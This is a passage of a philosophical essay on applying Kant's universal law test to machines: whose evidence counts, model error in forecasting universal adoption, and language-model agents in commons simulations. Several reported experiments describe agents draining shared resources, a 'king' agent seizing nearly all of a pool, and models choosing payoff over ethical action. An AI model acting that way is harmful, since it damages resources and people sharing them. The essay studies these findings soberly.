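Kant wrote in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that "an erring conscience is an absurdity", and that someone who has acted according to conscience has done all that we can require. He may therefore seem to side with the well-meaning but mistaken agent. In *Kant's Theory of Conscience*, Kahn argues that the first remark is a very specific claim with no bearing on the problem of moral knowledge. Kahn thinks the second rests on a strongly internalist argument, roughly one based only on how things look to the agent.

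In an essay of 1791, Kant allowed that I can be mistaken in judging that an act is right, but not about whether I judge it to be right. *An erring conscience is an absurdity* (2019) connects this with a shift in Kant's views around 1790, after which he treated conscience as an exclusively second-order capacity. On this view, conscience examines whether I have judged the matter properly, and ordinary judgment determines what I take to be right. The conscientious dispatcher can therefore be blameless even with the wrong siren policy.

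This suggests using the facts to judge whether the policy is right and the dispatcher's beliefs to judge whether the dispatcher is to blame. Kim and colleagues use one standard for both judgments.

In the passage about the erring conscience, Kant adds that a person must still enlighten his understanding about what his duty is. He describes the duty to cultivate one's conscience as only indirect. Timmermann's article on conscience and moral error, *Kant despre conștiință, datorie ”indirectă” și eroare morală*, examines how indirect duties can help prevent such errors. Such a duty would apply to the dispatcher who canceled his subscription, even if his siren policy passed the test on his remaining evidence.

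Kant is much stricter than Kim and colleagues about doubts that remain after inquiry. In *Quod dubitas, ne feceris*, Timmermann discusses a passage in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) on how conscience can guide our most difficult moral decisions. The paper's title, roughly "if in doubt, don't", is a maxim Kant quotes there. Kant says that I must be certain an act is right before I do it, and he rejects what he calls probabilism, the view that it is enough to think the act may well be right. His example is an inquisitor about to condemn a man to death for heresy. The inquisitor may sincerely believe that God wills it, but this belief rests on historical documents that could be mistaken, so he risks doing a terrible wrong.

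This rule, applied to universalization, would favor □ₐ over ◇ₐ, so an agent with mixed evidence about what would happen if everyone adopted the maxim would have to refrain. Hooker could reply that if an act is right whenever the agent *can* rationally believe that it would pass, then an agent with mixed evidence can be quite certain of being in the right. But the inquisitor would then seem to have the same excuse, if the documents were good enough to make his belief rational.

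A better defense of the diamond is that refraining is not always safe. The inquisitor can let the man go, but the driver in the braking example has no safe option. He will hit the pedestrian if he doesn't brake, and he may cause a crash behind him if he does. If he had to be certain of harming nobody, both options would be forbidden. A machine with a strict rule for doubtful cases would need a way to identify which of its options counts as doing nothing, and another rule for cases where doing nothing is also dangerous.

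### Whose beliefs count when the agent is software

A driverless ambulance may have no beliefs in the relevant sense, so the subscript in ◇ₐ has to refer to someone else. Kim and colleagues say that agent a is the software's designer. The reason, according to Hooker and Kim, is that present machines are not fully autonomous, so the human programmer is the agent, and the machine's rules must be ones the programmer can ethically put there. The verdict therefore depends partly on what the programmer knows and can rationally believe.

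This keeps the test from being empty for machines, but a designer's evidence soon goes out of date. Suppose she releases the siren software with good evidence that drivers respect sirens. Two years later, the ambulances' cameras have recorded thousands of drivers ignoring the sirens, and nobody has looked at the recordings. Her original decision was reasonable, but whether the plan still passes depends on whether the recordings count as evidence available to her. If they don't, a company's software could keep counting as ethical because the company never checks what its vehicles record, so the duty to inquire would have to continue after release.

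Large systems also have many designers. One engineer may know that the siren rule covers every trip, while another knows that drivers are losing patience. Neither alone can work out that the rule defeats itself, though the company could if the two talked.

The 2019 version of the ambulance formula suits software better in one respect, because a designer's rule runs in the whole fleet, while a human driver might reasonably think about only one ambulance. The 2019 version gives each ambulance its own variable, separate from the agent, and requires the siren to keep saving time for every ambulance. The 2021 version mentions only the ambulance that a controls.

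Hooker also describes when a machine could itself be the agent. His example is a household robot that leaves the dishes unwashed. Asked why, it explains that its joints are beginning to rust and that its mechanic advised it to stay away from water until it gets a protective coating. If its owner can routinely explain its behavior with such reasons, he can rationally regard it as an agent, even if he also understands its program. The test would then naturally use the robot's evidence instead of the designer's.

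Hooker thinks it may sometimes help to make designers legally liable for what their machines do, however careful they have been, as American product liability law already does with defects. He regards this as a way of creating good incentives, not as a judgment that the designer did wrong. A designer could therefore be liable for what a machine actually did, even though the ethical verdict would still depend on what the designer could rationally believe.

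If the machine runs the test itself, it must estimate what shops would do and also judge what the agent could rationally believe they would do. McDonald objected in 2022 that AI systems lacked the understanding of belief and rationality that the second task requires. That objection was about the systems of the time, but a machine running the test still has to do both tasks. Even a perfect forecast of the shops' behavior would settle only the fact-relative verdict, since the thief may not have had access to the forecast.

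Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, suggest polling people on whether the thief would get away with it, as a first approximation of rational belief. They admit that common opinions can be irrational. A split poll is also hard to interpret, because it might show that both answers are reasonable, in which case the theft passes, or just that many people have not thought about it.

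### Whether the test needs nonmonotonic logic

Powers thought that a Kantian machine would need nonmonotonic logic, in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion. Hooker disagrees in *Declarative Ethics for AI Systems*, a position paper in Nerode and Liu's *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024). The paper restates the generalization principle with two small changes. P now means simply "possible", and the diamond means "rational to believe, given available evidence", with no subscript to indicate whose evidence it is.

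Hooker's first argument is that the principle already allows for exceptions, because it tests an act together with its reasons. The rule "Do not use the siren" has exceptions, but a plan to use it when a patient's life is in danger already includes the relevant circumstances, so we can test it as it stands. This works for exceptions the agent has thought of, but Hooker and Kim also require the agent to regard the listed reasons as *sufficient*, which means acting whenever they apply. A driver who plans to use the siren for every life-threatening emergency would presumably switch it off if the noise were making a heart patient panic. If he has never considered this, his list of reasons is incomplete, and he could probably never complete it. Nonmonotonic logic is designed for reasoning with rules that hold "unless something unusual happens".

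The exceptions Powers had in mind also differ in that they are exceptions to factual generalizations, such as that lenders believe borrowers, which are needed to predict the universalized world. These generalizations are not among the agent's reasons, so making the reasons more specific does not help with the exceptions.

The second argument is that nonmonotonic logic describes a process of reasoning, while a test proposition only has to state the outcome. In Hooker's design, the machine's rules are all action plans, and a separate system uses machine learning to determine offline whether the test propositions are true. The formula therefore doesn't need a way to withdraw conclusions.

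This is true of the formula, but the verdict can change when evidence arrives. Before the dispatcher receives the study, he can rationally believe that sirens on every trip would go on saving time, so his plan passes. Afterward he can't rationally believe this, so the plan fails. He has lost a permission without losing any information, which ordinary deduction does not allow.

Hooker could accept this and reply that new data can lower a probability as well as raise it, so a learning system can revise its estimate without any special logic. That seems a fair defense of the design, as long as the offline system runs again whenever the evidence changes. If it tests the siren rule only once, before release, the ambulances will keep using the permission even after the evidence stops supporting it.

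## How a mistaken model of the world produces a wrong verdict

A designer who tests the siren rule with an inaccurate forecast of drivers' behavior can get a wrong verdict, meaning the opposite of what the same test would give with an accurate forecast. This can happen even if the designer had every reason to trust the forecast.

People wrongly permit a plan when they overlook a harmful response that would make it defeat itself if everyone adopted it. They wrongly forbid a workable plan when they exaggerate the collapse of a practice or ignore how people would adapt. Both mistakes are hard to discover from experience. A dispatcher who wrongly uses the siren on every trip still arrives sooner because other dispatchers don't do the same, and one who wrongly refrains never learns that he could have used it.

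### A missing link and an exaggerated one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a siren saves four minutes if every driver makes way and proportionally less if fewer do. Suppose also that a siren is worth using only if it saves at least two minutes. At present, 95 percent of sirens are for real emergencies and 95 percent of drivers make way, so a siren saves 3.8 minutes. If every dispatcher used sirens on every trip, only 30 percent of sirens would be for real emergencies.

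A designer might accurately measure that 95 percent of drivers now make way for sirens, but mistakenly assume that this rate would stay the same. The model would then predict a saving of 3.8 minutes, and the plan would pass. But the model omits the effect of how often sirens are genuine on how often drivers respond to them. If drivers would in fact make way only as often as sirens were genuine, the saving would be 1.2 minutes and the plan should fail.

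Another designer includes the link but makes it too strong. In this model, drivers respond in proportion to the share of sirens that are genuine, but ignore all sirens once that share falls below 70 percent. The dispatcher now has a more modest plan, which is to use the siren for every urgent call. If everyone adopted it, 60 percent of sirens would be genuine. The model predicts that the siren would then save no time, so the plan fails. If drivers would really go on responding in proportion, the siren would save 2.4 minutes and the plan should pass.

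A much smaller error is enough to produce a wrong verdict when the time saved is close to the two-minute requirement. Proportional drivers save the ambulance exactly two minutes when half of all sirens are genuine. If the true share would be 48 percent and the designer estimates 52, the plan will meet the requirement in the model but fall five seconds short in reality.

### Whether people ignore an unreliable alarm

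Experiments suggest that most people respond to an unreliable alarm less often, rather than not at all. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted 138 undergraduates during a demanding task with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students responded roughly as often as they could expect an alarm to be true, which psychologists call probability matching. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy. In other experiments, people who had experienced many false alarms responded more slowly, and some came to ignore alarms completely.

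Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who wants to be right as often as possible. She should respond to every alarm if more than half are true and to none if fewer are, so a model of ideal agents predicts that responses drop suddenly when the share of true alarms falls below 50 percent. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2016) found that people match probabilities even with money at stake and no pattern to exploit. Yet many of them rated the all-or-nothing strategy as better when they read a description of it. So the gradual response might not last if newspapers started telling drivers how few sirens were genuine.

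Drivers who thought harder might still make way for sirens, because pulling over takes only a few seconds and blocking an ambulance can lead to a death. A driver who considers blocking a genuine emergency twenty times worse than pulling over for nothing should make way as long as more than one siren in 21 is genuine. If all drivers reasoned like this, sirens on every trip would work at least as well as they do now, and the plan would pass.

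The students were not drivers, either. Drivers usually have a legal duty to make way, and they rarely find out whether a siren was genuine, so they may be slow to notice a change. The experiment also didn't include alarms that were true less than a quarter of the time, so we can infer little from it about a city where only one siren in ten is genuine.

Even if each driver responds gradually, the ambulance's progress may change abruptly. With five cars ahead of it in a single lane, all five have to move. If the drivers decide independently, the chance that all five move is 24 percent when three quarters of drivers make way, 3 percent when half do, and 0.1 percent when a quarter do. The ambulance can go around drivers who stay put if the road is wide, but on a narrow road the designer who predicted a sudden collapse is closer to the truth, despite being wrong about how individual drivers behave.

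### Counting who would act

To judge the fishing hook as Levine and colleagues propose, a machine would have to estimate how many vacationers want to use it. Suppose again that the lake starts to suffer damage once four people use the hook. If four people want to use it but the machine estimates three, it will wrongly permit the hook, and the opposite error will lead it to wrongly forbid the hook.

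A poll can easily be wrong by that much. Suppose four of the 20 vacationers want the hook, and the machine polls ten of them at random and doubles the number who say yes. Even if everyone answers honestly, the sample has a 29 percent chance of including at most one of the four. In that case, the machine estimates at most two interested parties and permits the hook.

People who have held back out of concern for the lake may be reluctant to admit that they want the hook, which makes the count too low and biases the verdict toward permission. The count can also be too high, biasing the verdict toward prohibition, if it includes people who like the idea but would never get around to buying a hook.

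### Deposits, credit records and other substitutes

A diner cancels her restaurant bookings whenever she no longer feels like going out, to keep her evenings flexible. Suppose a restaurant makes 10 on a table it fills and loses 40 on one that a diner cancels too late. If everyone adopted her maxim and diners cancelled one booking in four too late, the restaurant would lose 2.50 per booking on average. A model that includes only these gains and losses predicts that restaurants would stop taking bookings, so the maxim is judged to be forbidden.

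But restaurants can ask for a deposit. If late cancelers forfeit 20, the restaurant makes 2.50 per booking instead of losing 2.50, so it keeps taking bookings. The diner can still cancel, but she has to pay for it. Her maxim passes if her purpose was to keep her evenings flexible, and fails if it was to keep them flexible for free. The designer therefore needs to get both the restaurant's response and the diner's purpose right.

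Businesses under pressure often have several such options. *How do firms cope with economic shocks in real time*, a Bank of England paper, finds that energy-intensive British firms responded to the 2021–23 surge in energy prices by raising their own prices, building up cash and moving toward working from home. It finds little evidence of overall job losses or closures. A model in which a firm could only carry on as before or shut down would have missed most of this. Expensive energy differs from a breach of trust, though, and substitutes can be slow to appear, as they were in India after the microfinance defaults.

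Substitutes do not always help the agent. Suppose that universal false promising would lead lenders to rely on credit records, which exposed most would-be cheats. Lending would continue, but Karli's lie would fail. A model without credit records might predict that lending would stop, which would give the right verdict for the wrong reason. If the designer then let lending continue but still left out the records, the model would wrongly permit the lie, which shows that a more realistic model can give a worse verdict.

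### Why more data may not settle the question

A designer who learned drivers' behavior from records instead of assuming it would still have to extrapolate from a world in which only some people act on the maxim, because universal adoption is rare. Suppose ten cities have good records, and between 80 and 100 percent of sirens in each are genuine. The model in which drivers make way in proportion to the share of genuine sirens and the one in which they stop making way when that share falls to 70 percent make identical predictions for all ten cities. But if only 30 percent of sirens were genuine, the first model predicts that 30 percent of drivers would make way, and the second predicts that none would. The designer could not determine which model is right by collecting more records from the same cities.

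More generally, King and Zeng (2006) prove in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* that the further a prediction lies from the data, the more it depends on the choice of model. They warn that conclusions from models that fit the data well can rest largely on speculation, hidden in assumptions that few people would defend.

Extrapolation can still be useful. King and Zeng (2009) accept in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals* that their measures may be too cautious if a researcher's stronger assumptions are correct. But such assumptions need support from outside the data. For sirens, that support might come from evidence of how people treat other unreliable signals.

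The economist Robert Lucas identified a further problem, which remains even when a model fits perfectly. The forecasting models of his time had the form

*y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, e(t)).*

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, x(t) includes government policy, e(t) is a random shock, and θ is the fixed numbers that describe how people behave, such as how much of any extra income they spend. Economists estimated θ from past data and then simulated new policies by changing x. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, objected that θ reflects people's decisions, which depend on what they expect the government to do. If λ describes the policy rule, θ is a function of λ, written θ(λ), so a new rule changes θ.

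Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the effect can be. Firms hurry to invest when they expect the credit to end soon. He roughly calculated that switching on a credit that firms know to be brief could have about seven times the effect of switching on the same credit when they think it is permanent. In a more realistic version, where the credit lasts a year on average, the ratio was about four and a half.

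The 95 percent rate at which drivers make way today is like θ, because it describes how they respond to sirens under the present policy. If everyone used a siren on every trip, that would be a different policy. Lucas also pointed out that accurate short-term forecasts do not show that a model can evaluate a new policy. A system that predicts next week's traffic very accurately could therefore still be wrong about the universalized world.

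Lucas thought that people's responses could become predictable when a policy follows a stable rule that they understand. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This condition fits the universal law test well if, as Rawls held, everyone in the imagined world has long known the law. Researchers could compare cities with different, well-known siren policies to estimate how drivers' behavior varies with the rule. To do the same for false promising, they would need to compare societies that had lived under different rules about honesty, including some close to universal deceit, and it is hard to think of any.

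### Asking shop owners

Kim and colleagues propose asking shop owners how they would react to widespread theft. This avoids part of the problem, because the owners can consider the new situation directly and nobody has to extrapolate from how they behave now. But the owners may not know what they would do, or may not say.

Princeton University's *Employers not as open to hiring ex-cons as they claim* describes a test by the sociologists Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian. They sent young men with fictitious résumés to apply for jobs with 350 employers in Milwaukee, and months later surveyed the same employers by telephone. More than 60 percent of those who answered said they were likely to hire someone with a drug conviction. But only 17 percent of white applicants and 5 percent of black applicants with such a record had heard back.

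*Do Employers “Walk the Talk” After All?*, by Brauer, Day and Hammond, shows that the Milwaukee study cannot establish that what employers say has nothing to do with what they do, although many researchers have cited it as proof of this. Among the 156 employers with usable answers and results, only 11 had called back an applicant with a criminal record. That is too few to rule out a strong tendency for employers who sounded more willing to call back more often. The watch thief, however, needs to know whether enough shops would lock up their watches. Knowing which shops are likelier than others to do so does not tell him that, and the Milwaukee employers' answers were a poor guide to how many of them would call back.

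A larger German study, *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer 2024), found a different kind of error. The researchers sent fictitious applications for 3,002 apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to assess nearly identical applicants, and this time the employers knew the applicants were invented. A Turkish name reduced an applicant's actual chance of an invitation by seven percentage points but made no difference in the survey.

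Embarrassment could explain that result, but the survey also failed to match real behavior on a topic that should embarrass nobody. Employers in the survey were five points less likely to invite people who had dropped out of college than people who had never gone, while employers in actual hiring showed no clear preference. Excluding respondents who answered hastily or tended to give socially desirable answers did not improve the match.

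The best evidence that surveys can reflect real behavior comes from Switzerland, where some towns used to vote by secret ballot on whether to grant individual immigrants citizenship. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) reports a survey in which 1,979 residents of those towns judged invented applicants. In the most successful version, which showed two applicants side by side, the estimated effects of traits such as nationality were on average within two percentage points of those in the real votes. The match is impressive because the real votes had ended more than a decade earlier and the topic was sensitive.

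But the Swiss voters had decided by reading a short description and marking a ballot, which is much like answering a survey. A shop owner's response to universal theft would take months and depend on insurers, competitors and the price of locks. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives theoretical reasons to expect stated intentions to be less reliable when personal risk is high, as it would be for an owner who might lose the shop.

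People tend to overstate what they would pay for things. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a review of 77 studies in which the typical amount people said they would pay exceeded what they actually paid by as much as 39 percent. Suppose a shop owner says he would pay up to 1,300 a year for locked cabinets, which cost 1,100. If he overstates by 39 percent, his actual limit is about 935, and he would leave the watches where they are. Someone relying on the survey would then condemn the theft because of a security measure that the owner would not buy.

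A designer can't correct for this by assuming that people always exaggerate in the same direction. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere traveled around the United States with a Chinese couple, and only one of the 251 hotels and restaurants they visited turned them away. When he later wrote to ask whether these places would accept Chinese guests, 92 percent of those that answered said no. Dockery and Bedeian (1989), in *Attitudes versus actions*, argue that the study revealed a gap between real attitudes and what a questionnaire measures, rather than between attitudes and behavior, as people often suppose. LaPiere's hotelkeepers sounded less welcoming than they were, unlike the Milwaukee employers, who sounded more welcoming.

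A better method would be to ask shop owners what they did the last time thefts increased, and to check their answers against their purchases of locks and cameras. This would replace predictions with evidence of behavior, but it would bring back the problem of extrapolation, because even the worst-hit shops have not faced a world in which everyone who wants a watch steals one.

### Running the test on more than one model

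Since neither records nor surveys may identify the right model, a careful system could run the test on several. For the siren, these are the minutes saved if everyone adopted each plan:

| How drivers respond | Emergencies only (95% genuine) | All urgent calls (60% genuine) | Every trip (30% genuine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| In proportion to genuine sirens | 3.8 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
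| In proportion, but not at all below 70% | 3.8 | 0 | 0 |

Using the siren only for emergencies passes under every model, so the system can permit it without knowing which model is right. The other two plans pass under some models and fail under others.

Testing a plan on every combination of assumptions takes much more work as the number of uncertain assumptions grows. Ten assumptions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations. The designer must also decide which models are plausible enough to include. If every eccentric theory of driving is included, almost no plan will pass on all of them. But agreement among models that are all similar is little evidence that the verdict is right.

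The system could also report which premise the verdict depends on. For a plan to use sirens on all urgent calls, it is whether drivers would stop making way for sirens at some point above 60 percent. For a plan to use them on every trip, it is whether drivers would respond at all to the falling share of genuine sirens. The system could add that a plan passes if at least half of drivers would still make way, which gives researchers a specific share to measure. But a company that wanted to use its sirens more would also learn which assumption to adjust.

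When plausible models disagree, the system could withhold judgment. This is the most honest response, but the ambulance still has to leave with its siren on or off. If the system forbids a plan whenever it is in doubt, it will forbid many plans that would have worked. If it permits the plan instead, it will behave like the theorem provers that permit any action unless they have a premise that forbids it.

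A designer could instead weigh the two mistakes. If wrongly permitting a plan is nine times as bad as wrongly forbidding it, the system should permit the plan only when it is at least 90 percent confident that the plan passes. Kant's formula doesn't provide these weights, and basing them on the harm each mistake causes would add a concern with consequences, which the formula was supposed to avoid.

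The dispatcher could avoid the dispute by using the siren only for emergencies. But if drivers would really respond in proportion, patients with urgent but less serious conditions would then wait 2.4 minutes longer than necessary, because the siren would save them that much time even if every ambulance used it in such cases.

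## Language models as predictors of universal adoption

A dispatcher who doesn't know how drivers would respond to constant sirens could ask a language model. These models are trained on a lot of text about drivers, lenders and shopkeepers, so they might supply the facts that theorem provers need. For the false promise, a model would write the premises that Olson entered by hand, and the prover would check whether Karli's plan contradicted them.

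The model would have to predict what happens to a practice when everyone adopts a maxim, even if nobody has written about that practice. A model can seem to have this ability when it is reciting Kant's verdict on false promising, which it has read many times, or acting sensibly after someone tells it what universal adoption would do. The best-known experiment on universalization in language models tests how agents act on a prediction that the researchers gave them.

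### A fishery with the answer in the prompt

Giorgio Piatti and colleagues introduced the Governance of the Commons Simulation, or GovSim, in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents, all running on the same language model, share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, so the group can take 50 tons a month, or 10 tons each, from a full lake indefinitely. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery collapses. In two other scenarios with the same arithmetic, shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a river.

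Survival time is the number of months the resource lasts, up to twelve, and the survival rate is the share of runs that reach month twelve. Most of the fifteen models exhausted the resource within a month or two. GPT-4o did best, with an average survival time of 9.3 months across the three scenarios and a survival rate of 53 percent.

The researchers then borrowed the question that Levine and colleagues had studied in people, "what if everybody did that?" In a sentence added to each agent's memory, they warned that the stock would shrink by the following month if everyone caught more than f(t), the sustainable limit. (The paper defines f(t) as the limit for the whole group, but the warning is useful only if f(t) is each fisher's share.) Among cases that had not already reached twelve months, average survival rose by 4 months. Each agent's total harvest rose by 29 units, about a quarter of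 the 120 it could sustainably take in a year.

An agent that reads this sentence only has to stay below the stated number. It doesn't have to imagine five greedy fishers or work out how quickly the fish recover. The experiment therefore shows that many agents use a prediction about universal adoption when given one, but it doesn't show whether they can make such a prediction themselves.

Piatti and colleagues tested prediction separately. They gave each model 150 problems that asked for the sustainable limit on the assumption that everyone takes the same amount, and another 150 in which the model had to form its own belief about the others. Models that did better on either set also sustained the resource longer, with R² values of 0.76 and 0.82. But stronger models are better at most things, so this doesn't show that the calculation sustained the resource. The calculation also uses a known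 growth rule, and a lender has no such rule for how quickly trust declines.

### Whether the effect holds for newer models

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, repeated the fishery experiment with three runs per model and the same sentence. These are some of the survival times, in months:

| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
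|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 12 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2 | 12 |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 12 | 12 |

The sentence prevented collapse for models of middling ability. Llama-2-7B emptied the lake even with the sentence in its memory, while the strongest models survived without it. Without the sentence, the GPT-4o-mini agents caught 20 tons each in the first month and the lake collapsed. With it, they caught 120 tons each over the year, exactly the limit. GPT-4o's agents had been too cautious, and the sentence raised their yearly catch from 71 tons each to 116. So the number in the sentence seems to serve as a target as well as a warning against overfishing.

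Later models often sustain a shared resource without being given a sentence about universalization, though not always. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents received no such sentence and shared a pool of money that doubled each round. When all four had equal power, GPT-5 and o3 sustained the pool for twelve rounds in every run, while o4-mini did so in only 40 percent of runs. GPT-4o-mini also succeeded, despite its failure in GovSim. One likely reason is that agents in this game also earn a share of whatever they leave in the pool, which makes restraint more attractive.

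In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a fishery where an agent drops out if it can't cover a basic need each round. Even with plenty of fish, only 52.5 percent of the communities lasted twelve rounds without losing anyone to poverty. The figure rose to 75 percent when agents could write laws as short programs and vote on them, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The study did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

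In *Avalon-M1* (2026), fishers simulated by a model trained with collective rewards requested 1.00 to 1.06 times the sustainable quota, and the stock never collapsed. The instructions stated the quota, so these agents too only had to follow a given number.

### Agents that work out the consequences

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Social Dilemmas with LLM-based Agents via Consideration of Future Consequences*, come closer to having the agent itself make the prediction. They used prompts and interventions to make agents consider the future consequences of a decision, and the agents then behaved sustainably and earned high common rewards. However, considering the consequences of one's own decision is different from considering what would happen if everyone made it.

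Some agents universalize without being prompted to. When Curvo and colleagues mixed models in one fishery, a GPT-4o-mini agent caught 20 tons in the first month. A DeepSeek-V3 agent replied that the lake would run down if they all increased their catches, and suggested 10 tons each. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed. With four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini, the fish stock lasted all year. With the proportions reversed, it usually collapsed in the first month, before the agents could talk.

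A less familiar setting produced worse results. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents have spare electricity by day, need it at night, and share a reserve that recovers if they use it moderately. Each was told to keep its own supply running, but none was told to protect the reserve. They drew so much from it that they reduced their own later supply. On the practical reading, Kant's test should reject this kind of policy.

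An algorithm without any language model does derive the effects of universal adoption. Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026), in *Kant-Q*, give each agent a table that estimates, for every level of the fish stock, how good it would be if everyone took a given catch. After each month the agent learns whether all the others chose the same catch as it did. If they did, it updates one entry:

*Q(s, ā) ← (1 − α)Q(s, ā) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ā′)].*

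Here s is the stock, ā means that everyone takes catch a, r is the agent's own catch, and s′ is the next month's stock. The maximum is over the catches that everyone could take next month, γ is the weight on the future, and α sets how far each new experience changes the estimate. The agent ignores any month in which someone chose differently, so the table records only what happens when everyone takes the same catch.

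If five agents choose at random among eight possible catches, all five agree about once in 4,096 months, so agents that explored independently learned very little. Bharadwaj and colleagues solved this by giving the agents a shared random seed, so that they all tried the same catch at the same time. After training, the agents each took 10 tons from a full lake, and the lake lasted all twelve months, even in a version scaled up to 200 agents.

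Kant-Q learns the limit without being given it, but only by running through a million simulated months of universal adoption and ruining the lake as often as necessary. To learn about false promising the same way, it would need a simulated credit market whose lenders already reacted as real ones would. Kant-Q also requires everyone to be in the same position, and a single agent that always takes the maximum would prevent the others from learning about any smaller catch.

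### Knowing the limit and keeping to it

Borah tested knowledge and conduct separately. GPT-4o-mini answered all 50 questions about the sustainable share correctly. In one version of the game, an agent called the "king" moves last and may take everything the others have left. Yet as king, GPT-4o-mini took 96 percent of the remainder on average, and the pool collapsed in the first round. Ignorance of the long run is probably not the reason, because all six models given the knowledge tests recognized at least 92 percent of the time that restraint yields more over several rounds.

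"What if everyone did that?" is also harder to apply to the king, since nobody else can do what he does. A Kantian would have to ask what would happen if anyone who might be king did the same. The maxim of emptying the pool to get rich would probably still fail, because it would end the king's income.

More reasoning can make agents less cooperative. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a game in which four players each keep their points or give them to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. GPT-4o gave in 96 of 100 trials, while o1, a model built to reason at length, gave in 20. A player who gives one point gets back half a point, so keeping it is the better choice whatever the others do. But if all four give everything, they all double their points. o1 may have correctly answered "what if I keep mine?" instead of Kant's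 question, "what if everyone keeps theirs?" The effect was much smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which still gave in 93 of 100 trials with extended thinking on.

*When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) studies behavior closer to false promising, because in some of its games an agent can get the highest payoff only by doing something like breaking a contract. The models did not consistently choose the ethical action, and more capable models were not generally more likely to choose it.

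How a prediction is presented also affects how agents vote. In a controlled test, Rehm had agents vote on a law that would remove a member of the group. The law passed 8 percent of the time when the removal was immediate and a preview named the member, and 55 percent when the removal came later and the preview showed no effects. Giving voters the full program code did not eliminate the difference, even though most of them then described the removal in their own words.

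### Reciting Kant

A model trained on the *Groundwork* doesn't need to predict anything to answer that universal false promising destroys trust. Its answers may also change with the prompt. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) translates a model's answers about one scenario into logic. Under one prompt, Kantian ethics forbade every lie, but under another it permitted a lie to someone with diminished autonomy, for the sake of that person's dignity. A careful Kantian could reach different verdicts on different maxims, but nobody can consistently hold both of these rules. Neither rule includes how people would respond if everyone told such lies, which is what the universal law test depends on.

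A model can be consistent without accurately predicting what would happen if everyone adopted a maxim. *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) measures "universalizability" by whether a model applies its principles in the same way across contexts. A model could do well on that measure if it predicted that every practice it was asked about would collapse, whether or not it really would.

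Recitation would be especially hard to notice if the model supplied premises to a theorem prover. If asked for the premises about promises that Olson's system needs, the model might well give the rule that nobody believes promises if anyone makes a false one, because that rule leads to the textbook verdict. A model that understood lending better might say that belief declines as false promises become common, but Olson's system can't yet express "few" or "most", so the prover could use only the cruder rule.

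### Simulated populations

A designer could have many copies of a model play lenders and borrowers, give every borrower the same maxim, and see whether lending survives, rather than asking one model what lenders would do. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulation of prehistoric hunter-gatherers, whose moral types ranged from selfish to universally caring. Over 20 runs, the selfish agents did badly, and the universally caring and reciprocal agents survived most reliably. But each agent started with a handbook of facts about its world, and the program determined how hunting and robbery affected agents' health. There is no such handbook for trust, so the accuracy of a simulated credit market depends on how closely its lenders resemble real ones.

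So far, language models behave like people only to a limited extent. Borah cites SimBench, a benchmark built from twenty datasets on human behavior, on which even the strongest models matched people only modestly. In Borah's comparison, GPT-4o agents playing the king behaved most like human kings, while smaller models took three to four times as much. This comparison is rough, because the people played a single round and the agents played up to twelve.

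Simulated people also tend to be too alike. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes cases in which the agents' behavior is close to the human average but varies much less than human behavior does, and worse cases in which the average is wrong too. A correct average is not enough to model a practice that depends on how many people give up on it. Suppose drivers stop making way for sirens once the share that are genuine falls below a personal limit, and these limits are spread evenly from 20 to 80 percent. If 40 percent of sirens were genuine, a third of drivers would still make way. A simulation that gave every driver the average limit of 50 percent would predict that none would.

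Agents may predict behaviour better if they differ from one another in ways that have been measured in people. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) assigns agents different degrees of concern for others, based on a standard psychological measure, and finds that they then play a sequential trust-like game more as people do. This corrects the mix of personalities, but people with the same personalities might behave differently once everyone adopted a new maxim.

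Another difficulty is that a simulated borrower may repay for the wrong reason. *Behavior is Not Enough* (2026) points out that populations can behave identically even when only some of the populations have a norm, and that they may differ in stability. If simulated borrowers repay because a developer trained the model to be honest, lending in the simulation could survive conditions that would end it among people.

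### Predicting an unfamiliar practice

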